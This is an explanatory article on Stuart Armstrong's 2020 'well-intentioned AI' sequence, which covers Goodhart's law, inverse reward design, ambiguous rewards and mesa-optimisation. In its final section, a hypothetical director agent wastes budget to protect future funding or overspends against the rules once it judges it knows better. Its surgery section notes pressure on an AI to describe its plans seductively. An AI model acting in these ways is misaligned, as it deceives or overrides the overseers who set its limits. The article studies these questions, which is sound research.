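# Stuart Armstrong's "If I Were a Well-Intentioned AI": the 2020 thought experiment and what followed from it

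## The question Armstrong asked in 2020 and the ideas it started from

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue their designers' actual aims. *If I were a well-intentioned AI* (2020) is a sequence of four posts about alignment by Stuart Armstrong, who was working at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. It was published on the web forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The posts deal in turn with an image classifier, an agent in a maze, a very powerful AI assigned to cure cancer, and the director of a company division. The director stands in for a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues an objective, which may differ from the one its designers trained it on. The page that collects the posts is dated 22 January 2020, but the second and third posts are dated 27 and 28 February.

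Armstrong opens the sequence by asking whether an AI that really wanted to serve its designers' intended reward could do so, if it knew they had given it only a proxy reward. The intended reward is what the designers actually want, which they never show the AI in full, and the proxy is a measurable score used in its place. The AI in question also knows Goodhart's law, according to which optimising a proxy tends to break its link with the thing it stood for. A common approach in the field is to take a proposed safety measure and look for flaws in it. Armstrong does this in his own slides on *AI safety*, where he notes, for instance, that a "satisficing" agent, one that settles for good enough, may turn into a maximising one. In the sequence he reverses this approach by assuming the AI has good intentions and looking at what is still missing.

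Armstrong had often warned people against anthropomorphising AI systems, because it misleads them about what is going on inside, hides some failure modes and makes them think they understand more than they do. He sets aside his own warning here on the condition that somebody checks afterwards that the insights apply to real AI systems, and in particular that he has not slipped his own knowledge of human values into the examples. That condition is hard to meet, because a person who imagines being an ignorant machine still knows what a dumbbell is and that patients prefer to survive surgery.

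Armstrong expects one exercise to bear on many problems because he thinks they are, roughly, one problem. He lists Goodhart's law, machine learning's trouble with unfamiliar inputs, the "nearest unblocked strategy" (an optimiser forbidden one harmful route takes the closest one the ban does not cover), the impossibility of inferring a unique reward from the data, mesa-optimisation and even alignment as a whole. In each, he argues, an approximately specified goal looks adequate but turns out to be underspecified in dangerous ways. He adds that the differences between these problems often matter as much as the similarities. Mesa-optimisation fits the shared pattern least well, since a trained system could end up with a different objective even if its designers had specified theirs perfectly.

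### Goodhart's law and the limits of training data

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart requires only a noisy proxy. If the score equals the goal plus random error, selecting the highest scores also selects for large positive errors. When the goal and the error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, a score ten points above average indicates a goal value only about five points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this problem affects every inexact measure.

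In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy to values found only in unusual worlds, where it no longer tracks the goal. This can happen because someone fitted a simple curve to a narrow range of data, or because the relationship really changes beyond some point, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can measure. Armstrong gives his own example in *All I know is Goodhart*, of a nail factory whose proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal it makes. In ordinary production, that count tracks the number of nails fairly well. An agent powerful enough to take over the world's metal supply can keep raising the count while the output of real nails collapses.

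Causal Goodhart arises when an intervention changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades raises the measure without improving their learning. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different aims. In one possibly apocryphal story, the British authorities in India offered a bounty on dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

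Of these types, only the adversarial one requires a conflict of aims. Armstrong's premise that the AI is well-intentioned therefore rules out adversarial behaviour by the AI itself, though outsiders may still try to fool it. The other types require only an optimiser and a proxy, so a well-intentioned AI with a poor proxy is still exposed to them.

Extremal Goodhart is closely related to the familiar machine learning problem of out-of-distribution inputs, where a system faces inputs or situations unlike those in its training and its learned rules may give arbitrary answers. An agent can bring about such situations through its actions, while a classifier mostly just receives its inputs. Armstrong points out in *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II* (2020) that this makes it much easier for an agent to drift into an extremal solution.

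Why can training not simply settle what the designers meant? Take two candidate rewards, R₁ and R₂, that agree about everything in the training data D. Each makes the data equally probable, so by Bayes' rule

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = P(R₁) / P(R₂).

If two reward functions fit the training data equally well, training doesn't change their relative probability, and neither does more data of the same kind. Any preference between them comes from prior assumptions. Armstrong calls this the old problem of the unidentifiability of reward functions, and illustrates it with an agent that learned to reach a red door and now finds only a blue door and a red window. The difficulty doesn't depend on the agent's motives, because the data lacks the information it needs to choose.

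### The borrowed move: inverse reward design

An agent can stop treating the proxy as the goal. Armstrong takes this idea from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which proposes that a robot should treat its reward function as an observation about what the designer wants, made in a particular context. In the paper's running example, a designer, Alice, expects her robot to encounter grass and dirt on its way to a target, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, for which her reward gives no sensible guidance.

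The formal version models Alice as a fallible but competent designer. The probability that she writes a given proxy is proportional to exp(βV), where V is the expected intended reward from a robot following that proxy *in the training environment*, and β measures how good a designer she is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer a distribution over the rewards she may have intended from the proxy it received. Training contained no lava, so a reward that punishes lava heavily and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there, and the evidence does not favour either. The robot therefore learns that it has no useful information about lava, which a robot that takes the reward literally would never discover.

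To handle uncertainty about the reward, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case. It samples candidate rewards and picks the route that does best under the least favourable of them. They argue that maximising the average over the candidates would ignore the uncertainty, because it amounts to planning with a single averaged reward. If the prior over lava is centred on zero, for example, the robot would treat lava as harmless ground. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes the aim as a policy whose possible rewards have low variance.

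The experiments used small grid worlds with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test, and counted the runs in which the robot touched any. Robots using inverse reward design avoided lava far better than robots that maximised the proxy. In one variant, two sensors agreed throughout training but disagreed in the test, where lava resembled the target on one sensor, and the robot went to the target on which both agreed. In another, the designer forgot that lava existed and the robot had no lava detector, only fifty raw measurements per square, but it still avoided the lava. Every method did much worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which forces each strange square into a familiar category before the robot evaluates it.

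Armstrong complains that this is too conservative, meaning that the AI chooses actions that are acceptable under many candidate rewards, even if it performs somewhat worse. He describes the paper as recommending an extreme form of conservatism, when an AI could also flag a doubtful case, answer "don't know" or ask. This is a fair description of the experiments. In one setting the robot tends to stay where it is whenever the candidates disagree sharply, and in the setting that worked best it falls back on behaviour resembling what it did in training. But the description is less fair to the paper's recommendations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" as readily as lava, mention asking for help in their introduction, and expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to the problem, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

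### "When Goodharting is optimal"

*When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), dated 19 December, considers when an agent that is unsure of the intended reward should devote all its effort to one candidate. In it, a couple of months before the sequence, Armstrong defended maximising the average, the policy that inverse reward design rejects. He later explained that this work also grew out of imagining himself as a well-intentioned AI.

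A robot stands on a row of three squares. Each turn it can move one square or stay put. It has two candidate reward functions. One gives 1 for every turn in the left square, and the other gives 1 for every turn in the right square. The robot assigns them credences of 50.1% and 49.9%, and it cannot learn more. To maximise expected reward, it goes left and stays there forever, for an expected reward of 0.501 per turn against 0.499 on the right. The right-hand reward has no influence on where the robot ends up because its credence is 0.2 percentage points lower, which looks like Goodhart's law at its worst.

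Armstrong replies that an agent caring only about the right-hand reward would have approved the policy before anyone knew the credences, when its reward was as likely to come out ahead as behind. If the robot commits itself to the likelier reward, this agent has an even chance of getting everything, which gives it an expected 0.5 per turn. If the robot instead shares its time, staying n turns at each end, it wastes a turn in the middle on every crossing, and the agent gets n/(2n + 2) per turn. That is 0.25 for n = 1 and 0.45 for n = 9, and it is always less than 0.5. So both sides would accept the gamble in advance, and the loser would object only after learning the credences. By the same reasoning, backing the less likely reward or tossing a coin would be just as good in advance.

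The argument is sound for this robot, and it is useful because it shows how much the fear of Goodhart's law depends on features that the robot's world lacks. Armstrong names four conditions under which he thinks people don't need to unduly fear Goodhart effects.

The agent must weigh all the candidate rewards by their probabilities rather than maximise only the most likely one. These two policies differ in general, but they coincide for the two rewards above, because whatever increases one does nothing for the other.

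The intended reward must be among the candidates, and the learning process must not penalise it. Armstrong considers this the hardest condition to ensure. Human preferences are complicated, proxies are simple, and most learning methods favour simplicity, explicitly or implicitly. The gamble is then no longer even, because the intended reward is likely to be outweighed. If it is missing from the candidates, no weighting can recover it. "Inverse Reward Design" likewise warns that its method cannot be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward.

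The candidate rewards must also be on a common scale. An agent with 1% credence in a reward that can reach 1,000 and 99% credence in one that can reach 1 will pursue the unlikely one. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, because an agent with many candidate rewards will focus on those that are easy to increase and not too improbable. Some cases of extremal Goodhart are examples of this problem, and he believes rescaling the rewards removes them but introduces small distortions.

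Finally, if the intended reward has diminishing returns, the learning process must include that fact. If the reward for the next turn in a square is only 1/(log n + 1) after n turns there, it falls to about 0.30 after ten turns and about 0.13 after a thousand. A discount rate makes later rewards count for less, so the robot cannot put off one side forever. Whatever that rate is, as long as neither credence is zero, the best policy returns to both squares infinitely often. The reward in the left square keeps falling until it is worth walking to the neglected right square, and later the reverse happens. Armstrong suspects that diminishing returns account for much of what people fear in Goodhart's law, since a universe with twice the friendship and no fun is not a fair exchange for one with both. A commenter objected that the exact rate at which returns diminish may be hard to infer, and that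 slowly diminishing candidates would dominate the average. Armstrong proposed rescaling those candidates too, which stops them from dominating but does not make the rate easier to infer.

Even where the conditions fail, the damage depends on whether the robot can satisfy the candidate rewards together. Armstrong adds a compromise square that gives 0.7 under the left-hand reward and 0.5 under the right-hand one. Its expected value is 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5 = 0.600, compared with 0.501 for going left, so the robot chooses it. The robot would make the same choice if its credence in the left-hand reward were anywhere from 50% up to 62.5%. A robot that maximised only the likelier reward would still go left, which is the argument for weighing all the candidates. If the compromise square instead gave 1.5 under the left-hand reward and −0.1 under the right-hand one, its expected value would be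 0.702. The robot would still choose it, even though doing nothing would be better under the right-hand reward.

All this assumes that the agent can learn nothing more about its reward. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed this out in a comment and added that when an agent can learn more, optimising the most likely or the average reward instead is almost always worse. Armstrong agreed. In the robot's case, one truthful answer about which square counts would raise its expected reward from 0.501 per turn to 1.

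In the second post of the sequence, Armstrong suggests that even a vague hint would help an AI that is "well-intentioned, but not well-informed". Its designers could tell it that they are afraid of Goodhart effects. If the four conditions are the right ones, an AI that already weighs all its candidate rewards can then infer that at least one of three things is true, even if the designers don't know which: the intended reward has diminishing returns, the learning process has given that reward too little probability, or the scales are wrong.

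## The first two posts: an image classifier and a maze with ambiguous rewards

Armstrong starts with an image classifier, which can only label the pictures it receives. He considers two known ways such systems fail. In one case, researchers looked for the images that most strongly triggered a network that recognised dumbbells, and found that they showed dumbbells mixed with the arms holding them. Armstrong presumes that almost every dumbbell in the training pictures came with a flexed arm, so the network used the arm for classification too. The network still did well on its test set.

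His other case is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly to fool a system. For example, adding faint, carefully chosen noise to a photograph of a panda can make a classifier label it "gibbon", even though a person still sees a panda.

### Splitting the category

Armstrong concedes at the outset that good intentions cannot make up for information the classifier never received. The AI starts much as the robot does in inverse reward design, with labels in place of the reward. It treats the labelled pictures as examples of the category people have in mind, selected by somebody in a particular context, and not as a definition of it. It therefore asks which features could distinguish dumbbells from everything else, instead of how closely a new picture resembles its dumbbell pictures. It finds at least two, which Armstrong calls "metal with knobs" and "flexed arms", though the AI would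 have only its own internal labels for them.

The AI cannot tell from the training pictures which feature matters. If k features always appear together, and the category requires some combination of them, 2ᵏ − 1 categories fit every picture equally well. Two features allow three categories (the metal, the arm, or both), and ten allow 1,023.

Now the AI receives a picture of a flexed arm with no dumbbell. An ordinary classifier would give it a high dumbbell score. An AI that has split the category gives it a high score for "flexed arms" but a low one for "metal with knobs", and takes the mismatch as a warning that it may be about to make a mistake. Armstrong mentions other possible warnings: existing methods may detect that the image is out-of-distribution, an unusual pattern of neurons may produce the high score, or a separate model may find that the picture stands out from the training set.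 Any of these should prompt the AI to split its categories if it has not already done so.

What it does next depends on the options its designers gave it. If it has to choose between "dumbbell" and "spaceship", it should answer "dumbbell", since the arm is clearly closer to a dumbbell, and attach a warning if it can. If it can answer "don't know", it should say that the picture is slightly dumbbell-like but that the classification is very uncertain. A classifier with many categories can always express similar uncertainty by spreading its probability evenly over them.

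Asking the programmers is the AI's best option when it can do so. The split makes asking much more useful because the AI can ask which of the two features they meant, which is easier to answer than a general request for help. In the example with ten features, ten yes-or-no answers about whether each feature is required would show which of the 1,023 possibilities they meant. Armstrong compares this with a method that separates an image into background and "semantics", the part that carries its meaning, and filters out changes in the background. His AI would make the separation but let the programmers decide which part is which.

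He also suggests that people decide how conservative the AI should be based on how dangerous they think its errors would be. He adds that even a seemingly safe system can be manipulative, so perhaps the AI should be slightly more conservative than people allow for. It is strange for an obedient classifier to depart from its instructions like this, though it does so in the safer direction.

### The panda and the limits of good intentions

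Some of the same methods help with the panda. The AI can attack itself by building extreme adversarial examples, then check whether a new picture shares features with them. It can also be suspicious of a picture that scores unduly high in one category. An attacker may know all the AI's internal mechanisms, including the ones that detect attacks, so Armstrong suggests randomising key parts of the detection or falling back on extreme conservatism.

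The AI cannot conclude from any of this that the picture is not a gibbon. At best, it can detect a pattern of small changes that its other pictures lack. For all it knows, people can see those changes and mean "gibbon" by them. Armstrong admits that the AI lacks the information to settle this, because it is not human and does not know the true categories.

He proposes giving the AI more information about people, such as examples they consider adversarial and pairs of images they consider basically identical. The AI would use these to learn which differences people ignore, without needing to copy anyone's defences. Its good intentions would at least ensure that it used the examples for this purpose.

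### Does the AI already see as people do?

A commenter who had reread the posts argued that Armstrong's imagined AI starts with a human advantage, because it already models the world using human-like assumptions. Without them, an AI might not divide a picture into "metal with knobs" and "beefy arm". It might instead find "hand holding metal handle", "knobs" and "forearm", or some combination of hundreds of edge detectors. To divide pictures as people do, it would need some notion of what counts as a thing and how large things tend to be. It might also need to understand that one object can hide part of another, and that both occupy a three-dimensional space the picture only implies.

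Armstrong replied that this might be a good critique in general but did not apply to the classifier. He had chosen the two categories to make the example easy for human readers to follow. His main point was about detecting out-of-distribution images, which requires only that the images differ in ways the AI can detect. The commenter answered that detection has the same problem, because the AI needs a distribution similar to the human one to flag the images people would want flagged, and mismatches between the two make adversarial examples possible.

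Armstrong is right about the bare arm. If the AI uses the commenter's alternative division into handle, knobs and forearm, the picture has only one of the usual three parts, so the AI still detects that something is wrong. Many different ways of dividing up the picture would work equally well.

But the commenter is right about detection in general. Every new photograph differs somehow from the training set, and an AI that flagged all of them would be useless. It needs to know which differences matter, and the panda shows that its own measure of difference can be badly wrong by human standards. Asking a programmer depends even more on shared features, because the programmer can say whether the arm matters but can hardly say whether a combination of edge detectors does. Armstrong's advice to treat labels as evidence therefore still holds, but his methods for acting on it work only as far as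 the AI's features resemble human ones. The commenter did not think this ruined the approach. In the commenter's view, some human assumptions were bound to be included, and the useful task was to identify them and see whether researchers could reproduce them in a machine.

### How average scores hide the problem

The dumbbell network relied on arms because of a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. On many benchmarks, the models that do best on familiar data also do best on out-of-distribution data, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". People often take this to mean that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

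In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the pattern is often an artefact of averaging. Their gradient-based method, OODSelect, searches a benchmark's out-of-distribution examples for subsets where the pattern fails. Across widely used benchmarks, they found subsets in which higher accuracy on familiar data predicted *lower* accuracy, some containing over half of the standard out-of-distribution set.

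An average can hide this. Suppose model A scores 80% on familiar pictures and model B scores 90%. Half of the unfamiliar pictures show dumbbells in new gyms, with arms, and here A scores 60% and B scores 80%. The other half show dumbbells lying on the floor, where A scores 50% and B only 40%, because B has learned to rely more on arms. B's average on the unfamiliar pictures is 60% and A's is 55%, even though B does worse on half of them.

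OODSelect looks for subsets where the pattern fails, so it is not very surprising that it finds some. Their size is more informative, as is Salaudeen and colleagues' description of them as semantically coherent, meaning that the pictures in them belong together by content. The result supports Armstrong's decision to have the AI examine each picture for warning signs, because a good average score would not reveal the problem to the AI's designers. But the result does not show that the AI would recognise the pictures where the pattern fails as unusual.

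### Six rewards in a maze

In the second post, the AI is an agent that can act. Armstrong takes the example from an earlier post. The agent learned to reach a red door in a maze where the door was the only red object, and each training episode ended when it arrived. Now it finds only a blue door and a red window.

The agent's training is compatible with a reward for reaching a red door, any door or any red object. Because the episodes ended on arrival, the agent also never learned whether the reward was for reaching the target or for staying there. That gives six possible rewards, and Armstrong considers the three for staying less likely.

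| What the designers may have meant | Reward for reaching it | Reward for each turn next to it | Where it is in the new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red door | Candidate 1 | Candidate 4, less likely | Nowhere |
| A door | Candidate 2 | Candidate 5, less likely | The blue door |
| A red object | Candidate 3 | Candidate 6, less likely | The red window |

Real agents face the same ambiguity. Two groups of researchers have since trained agents in a maze to seek out a yellow line, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. Both reported an agent that preferred the gem. It followed colour rather than shape, which was consistent with its training.

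Sometimes the training data contains the answer but ordinary training fails to use it. *The Inner Alignment Problem* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an imaginary environment where pressing a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, which always lights ten seconds later. The designers reward the agent when the lamp turns on. An agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants the lamp on will behave identically, so a training process that selects agents by their behaviour cannot separate them. But a well-intentioned agent that treats its reward as evidence could work out that the reward comes from the lamp, because it arrives only after the ten-second delay. Armstrong's maze has no such clue, so the agent has to act under uncertainty.

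### What the agent should do

The maze has no red doors, so the agent can't affect either red-door reward and can ignore both. If the intended reward is for reaching a door or a red object, a single visit is enough, so the agent should visit both the blue door and the red window. The order depends on the distances and on how likely it thinks each reward is. After both visits, each reward for reaching something is either mistaken or already collected. Only the rewards for staying in place remain relevant, so if the episode continues, the agent stays forever at whichever place is more likely to be right. It therefore spends nearly all of its time pursuing rewards it considered improbable, without sacrificing any of the others.

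An example shows how much an answer from the designers would be worth. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it should reach a door and a 40% chance that it should reach a red object. The red window is 4 steps away, the door is 10 steps away, and the two are 8 steps apart. Reaching the correct target gives a reward of 1, multiplied by 0.95 for every step the agent has taken by then.

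- Window first: 0.4 × 0.95⁴ + 0.6 × 0.95¹² = 0.650
- Door first: 0.6 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.4 × 0.95¹⁸ = 0.518
- Knowing the answer beforehand: 0.4 × 0.95⁴ + 0.6 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.685

The agent should go to the window first, although the door is more likely to be right. This holds unless the agent is more than about 88% sure of the door, because the detour delays its arrival there by only two steps. For the same reason, asking is worth at most 0.035. If the agent had to stand still while it waited for an answer, it would wait one step but not two.

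Asking is more valuable if a wrong guess is final. Suppose the first visit to either place ends the episode, as reaching the door did in training. The agent would now choose the door, for an expected reward of 0.359, against 0.326 for the window. If it knew the answer, it would still expect 0.685, so asking is worth up to 0.326, about nine times as much as before. The agent would wait up to twelve steps for a reply.

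Asking also helps when the agent has to decide where to stay. Suppose it has visited both places, is standing at the door, and has credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in the two rewards for staying. A reward of 1 per turn, discounted at the same rate, adds up to 20, so staying at the door is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12. If the agent could learn the answer immediately, it would expect 12 + 0.4 × 0.95⁸ × 20 = 17.3. With credences of 0.99 and 0.01, the answer would add only about 0.13. Armstrong notes in a footnote that how much the agent will give up to learn the answer depends on the relative probabilities of the two remaining rewards.

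He suggests that the agent might ask by running another training example with different specifications. A maze with a blue door and a red window would be enough, if the designers rewarded the agent at the right one. Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter issue *The normative questions we should be asking for AI* summarises a related argument by Matthew Barnett. Barnett starts from the same unidentifiability and argues that the correct way to extend an objective to new situations depends on human values, so even making an agent pursue a given objective depends on them. Shah agrees that the agent needs some further information, but suggests that this could take another form, such as making the agent corrigible, so that it lets people correct it. The maze agent fits Shah's suggestion fairly well, because it doesn't need a theory of what people value as long as it can ask which object they meant and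 will accept the answer.

The agent can ask about the candidates it has thought of, but its list may be incomplete. Armstrong says that other rewards are possible and that these six are "the most obvious", but they are obvious to a person, who thinks of doors and colours. The training data would fit a reward for ending the episode just as well, or one for getting out of the maze, in which case an agent that stood beside the door forever would fail. This is the commenter's objection again, and it is more serious here than with the bare arm, because the agent's whole policy depends on which candidates it considers.

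### Alternating, and learning from the designers' fears

The agent can easily visit both the door and the window in one plan, but it cannot stay at both at once. If it stays at the door forever, it gives no weight in practice to the possibility that it should be at the window. The same newsletter issue, *The normative questions we should be asking for AI*, reports a general form of this worry from Abram Demski, who argues that an agent that maximises the average of its candidate goals may in effect ignore some of them when they overlap too little.

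If the rewards for staying have diminishing returns, the agent should alternate between the door and the window, like the robot on its row of squares. It stays longer at each when they are farther apart, because it earns no reward during the turns it spends crossing.

The agent may not know whether returns diminish, but its designers' fear of Goodhart effects is evidence that they do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent thinks diminishing and constant returns are equally likely, and that its designers would express this fear with probability 0.9 if returns diminish and 0.3 if returns are constant. When they express it, Bayes' rule raises the probability of diminishing returns from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75%, which gives the agent more reason to alternate.

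How much the agent learns from its designers' fear depends on what they know about the agent. Armstrong notes that his AI already averages over its candidate rewards, so it would help to know whether the designers are aware of this. If they think it simply maximises the likeliest reward, they might be equally afraid whether or not returns diminish. The probability of fear would then be 0.9 in either case, and the agent's estimate that returns diminish would stay at 50%. If they know that it averages and are still afraid, their fear must have another source. That could be diminishing returns, but the agent could also be giving the intended reward too little probability or have the candidates on the wrong scales. Alternating between the door and the window helps if returns diminish, but not if the designers wanted the agent to leave the maze.

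## The last two posts: cancer surgery, a company division, and the response of readers

A maze agent that stands beside the wrong door does little harm, but in the third post Armstrong gives his AI a great deal of power over the world and assigns it to cure cancer. He makes it powerful because a powerful optimiser is one of the easiest ways to reach the unusual worlds of extremal Goodhart. The AI has seen examples of surgeons cutting out tumours, each with a score indicating roughly how many cancerous cells remained in the patient afterwards. It can cut out the growth with a scalpel, as the surgeons did, cut it out much more effectively with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid. Acid gets the best score because it leaves no cancer cells.

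### What usually comes with a successful operation

The AI would use the scalpel under apprenticeship learning, in which a system imitates human experts as closely as it can. The scores let it do a little better than the average surgeon, since it can copy the best operations and combine their best features, but it can't improve much beyond that. Armstrong treats imitation as the safe starting point for the AI's exploration.

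The laser and the acid are both out of distribution, and both raise the score, so the AI needs some other way to tell them apart. Armstrong has it collect follow-up data on the surgeons' patients and look for what else tends to accompany a high score. It might find that when the score is high, patients are more likely to survive the operation, live for years afterwards, thank the surgeon, pay more taxes, develop dementia and complain about pain. People who live longer pay more tax and have more time to develop dementia. Complaints about pain accompany a high score because patients whose operations failed complain about other things instead.

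Armstrong calls these accompanying features the "web of connotations" around successful surgery. His AI maximises the score while keeping the distribution of these features close to that of the surgeons' successful patients. Laser patients can survive, pay taxes and complain, while patients dissolved in acid cannot, so the AI prefers the laser. It can reject the acid without knowing that survival is good, because the surgeons' successful patients usually survived.

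For the same reason, it preserves features that nobody wants. Armstrong admits that the AI would make sure to cause some excessive pain, avoid reducing its patients' risk of dementia, and push them to thank it and fill out their tax returns. If it puts too much weight on preserving the features, it goes back to using the scalpel.

### Permission to change things

The obvious remedy is to ask people which features they care about. As with the classifier, the AI's features are unlikely to match human words neatly, but Armstrong expects it to learn over time which ones people think in terms of. He thinks it would be especially useful for people to tell the AI which features it may ignore or minimise. They could do this by describing hypothetical operations better than any in the data, or by judging descriptions the AI proposes. The AI could learn from a description of an operation with no cancer,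 no pain, a quick discharge and a low bill that it may reduce pain, even though pain normally accompanies success.

Even then, the AI shouldn't minimise pain without limit, because "not in pain" is another proxy. A patient drugged into permanent cheerfulness feels no pain, but lacks various signs of a good life that normally accompany freedom from pain. Armstrong's AI therefore optimises a feature only until the features that usually accompany it start to disappear.

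He makes the AI more cautious still, because people underestimate their own uncertainty even when they try not to. The AI starts with small changes, gets feedback on them and on how people imagine the next ones, and gradually makes larger changes. It also distrusts the feedback, because it is better than people at finding unexpected ways to raise the score. Since people choose the options that sound attractive, it is also under pressure to describe its plans seductively, even if it doesn't intend to. People who tune and replace AI systems add a similar selection pressure, which the AI could try to estimate if it knew why they had replaced its predecessors.

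Armstrong contrasts this gradual relaxation with the permanent caution he attributes to inverse reward design. Relaxing gradually is a sensible way to use feedback, but it has a weakness he doesn't discuss. If the AI compares each change only with the previous one, a long series of small, approved changes can lead to an operation that nobody would have approved at the start. To avoid this, the AI would also have to keep comparing its results with the original patients.

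### Is this easier to calibrate?

Armstrong compares his method with quantilisers, which are designed to limit Goodhart effects by optimising only partially. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human surgeon might take, ranks them by score and picks at random from the best fraction q. If surgeons would use acid once in a billion operations and q is 1%, the quantiliser picks from the best hundredth of ordinary operations, so the chance of acid rises at most a hundredfold, to one in ten million. It could choose acid every time if q were as small as one in a billion.

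He objects that people have no guidance on where to set q. They would have to estimate both how harmfully the AI could exploit the proxy and how modest its target must be to prevent that. He argues that preserving a distribution of features is easier to calibrate, and to improve, if the AI can get human feedback.

The surgery example can test this claim with some invented numbers. Let R be the surgery score and Q a measure of how typical the outcome is of successful operations, and let the AI choose the treatment with the highest value of

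R + a log Q,

where log is the natural logarithm and a sets how much the AI cares about typicality.

| Treatment | R | Q | Value at a = 0.001 | Value at a = 0.02 | Value at a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalpel | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.799 | 0.786 | **0.731** |
| Laser | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.947 | **0.890** | 0.650 |
| Acid | 1.00 | 0.000000001 | **0.979** | 0.586 | −1.072 |

The AI dissolves the patient if a is too small and imitates the surgeons if a is too large. It uses the laser when a is between about 0.003 and 0.065. That is a fairly wide range, but somebody still has to find it, and the right value depends on how the designers write the score. If they marked operations out of 100 instead of 1, an AI with a = 0.02 would choose acid. A quantiliser doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

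The result also depends on what the follow-up data records. If the data barely reflects deaths, so that the AI gives acid a Q of 0.01, then at a = 0.02 acid is worth 0.908 and beats the laser.

Feedback helps to narrow down a. If the designers approve of the laser and reject the acid, a must lie in the range where the laser ranks higher. But this doesn't settle every new case. A drug with R = 0.97 and Q = 0.001 would rank above the laser only if a were below about 0.005, so the AI would have to ask about the drug too. Armstrong is right that people can judge a described patient more easily than they can choose a value of q. His method still has a calibration problem, which the AI reduces by asking more questions.

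### The later formula

The log Q term comes from Armstrong's later post on model splintering, not from the third post, which contains no formula. Model splintering is the breakdown of features or concepts when one model of the world replaces another. In the later post, Q is the probability that the AI's model of its training environment assigns to an outcome. Armstrong wants to prevent failures such as an AI learning to tell happy humans from sad ones and then replacing the humans with humanoid robots. The training data contained no robots, so nothing in it led the AI's reward to penalise them.

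To combine typicality with the training reward, he proposes maximising

(R_max − R) × log Q,

where R_max is the highest reward in the training environment. As printed, this doesn't work. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so for any reward up to R_max the product is at most zero, and it reaches zero whenever R = R_max. The penalty therefore vanishes at the highest reward. If R_max is 1.00 in the surgery example, the scalpel gets −0.139, the laser −0.150 and the acid 0, so the AI chooses the acid. Armstrong also suggests adding a positive multiple of this product to R, but acid would still keep its full 1.00, and neither of the other treatments could reach that.

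The problem gets worse if acid scores higher than anything in training. Suppose the surgeons' best score was 0.85, and the AI applies the same formula to its new options. Both factors are negative for acid, and their product is about +3.1, so the AI gains by choosing something unusual. The simple sum in the table avoids this error. Armstrong offers his formula as one of many possible definitions, and the error doesn't affect the underlying idea.

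He thinks even the intended version is almost certainly too restrictive to be useful. If time is one of the features, every date after training is abnormal, and if the people in the training data share some characteristic, the AI penalises outcomes involving people without it. He suggests adding more positive and negative examples, or explicitly allowing some features to vary. For example, working digestion and brain activity go together in healthy people, but designers could let a medical AI separate them and focus on the brain. This is much the same as the permission to ignore features in the surgery example, and it again relies on people knowing which features to let vary.

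### The director of a division

The first three posts are about what a well-intentioned AI should do. The fourth, on mesa-optimisation, also considers people who cannot tell whether an AI is well-intentioned. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term for cases where a trained system is itself an optimiser. A mesa-optimiser need not be a separate agent within a larger system, but Armstrong imagines it as one to make the exercise possible.

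Armstrong imagines himself as the director of a company division that makes widgets. Management wants the company to achieve some overall purpose and has given the director a narrower goal, to make as many widgets as possible within a budget. The director also has a true goal, which management does not fully understand. If management understood that goal and all its implications, it could get exactly the behaviour it wanted or turn the director off.

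Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of well-intentioned director. An aligned agent shares the company's final goal and treats its assignment to make widgets as information about what management thinks will help. It doesn't value widgets for their own sake. A controlled agent pursues the assigned goal while keeping management accurately informed and able to change the agent's objectives. It doesn't care about the company's final goal and would sacrifice it for more widgets or more control by management, unless its design prevents this. A third design combines the company's goal with a desire to remain under control.

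To show how these agents differ, Armstrong adds a typical budget rule. If the director underspends, management cuts next year's budget. If the director overspends, management reprimands the director, or dismisses them if it happens too often, but does not change the budget. The table gives his predictions for agents that are smart and powerful compared with management. Question marks show where he is very unsure.

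| Situation | Aligned | Controlled | Aligned and controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible widgets made with 90% of the budget; next year needs 90% | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| All possible widgets made with 90% of the budget; next year needs 100% | Waste the remaining 10% | ? | Waste it? |
| Whole budget spent; widgets are unusually valuable this year | Overspend | Do nothing | Overspend |

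In the second situation, the aligned agent wastes money to protect a budget that it knows the company will need. The controlled agent also wants to protect the budget, because it needs the money for widgets, but it doesn't want to mislead management about its costs. Armstrong thinks the controlled agent would probably spend everything and report doing so. If it couldn't report this, it might leave the money unspent. The combined agent is more willing than the controlled agent to waste the money because it also cares about the company.

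In the third situation, the aligned and combined agents overspend to make the valuable extra widgets. The controlled agent leaves that decision to management, though it may report the opportunity if its design allows.

An aligned agent that knows less than management would do nothing in any of the three situations, because it would trust management to have chosen its assignment well. So the same agent, with the same good intentions, starts to depart from its instructions once it believes it knows better.

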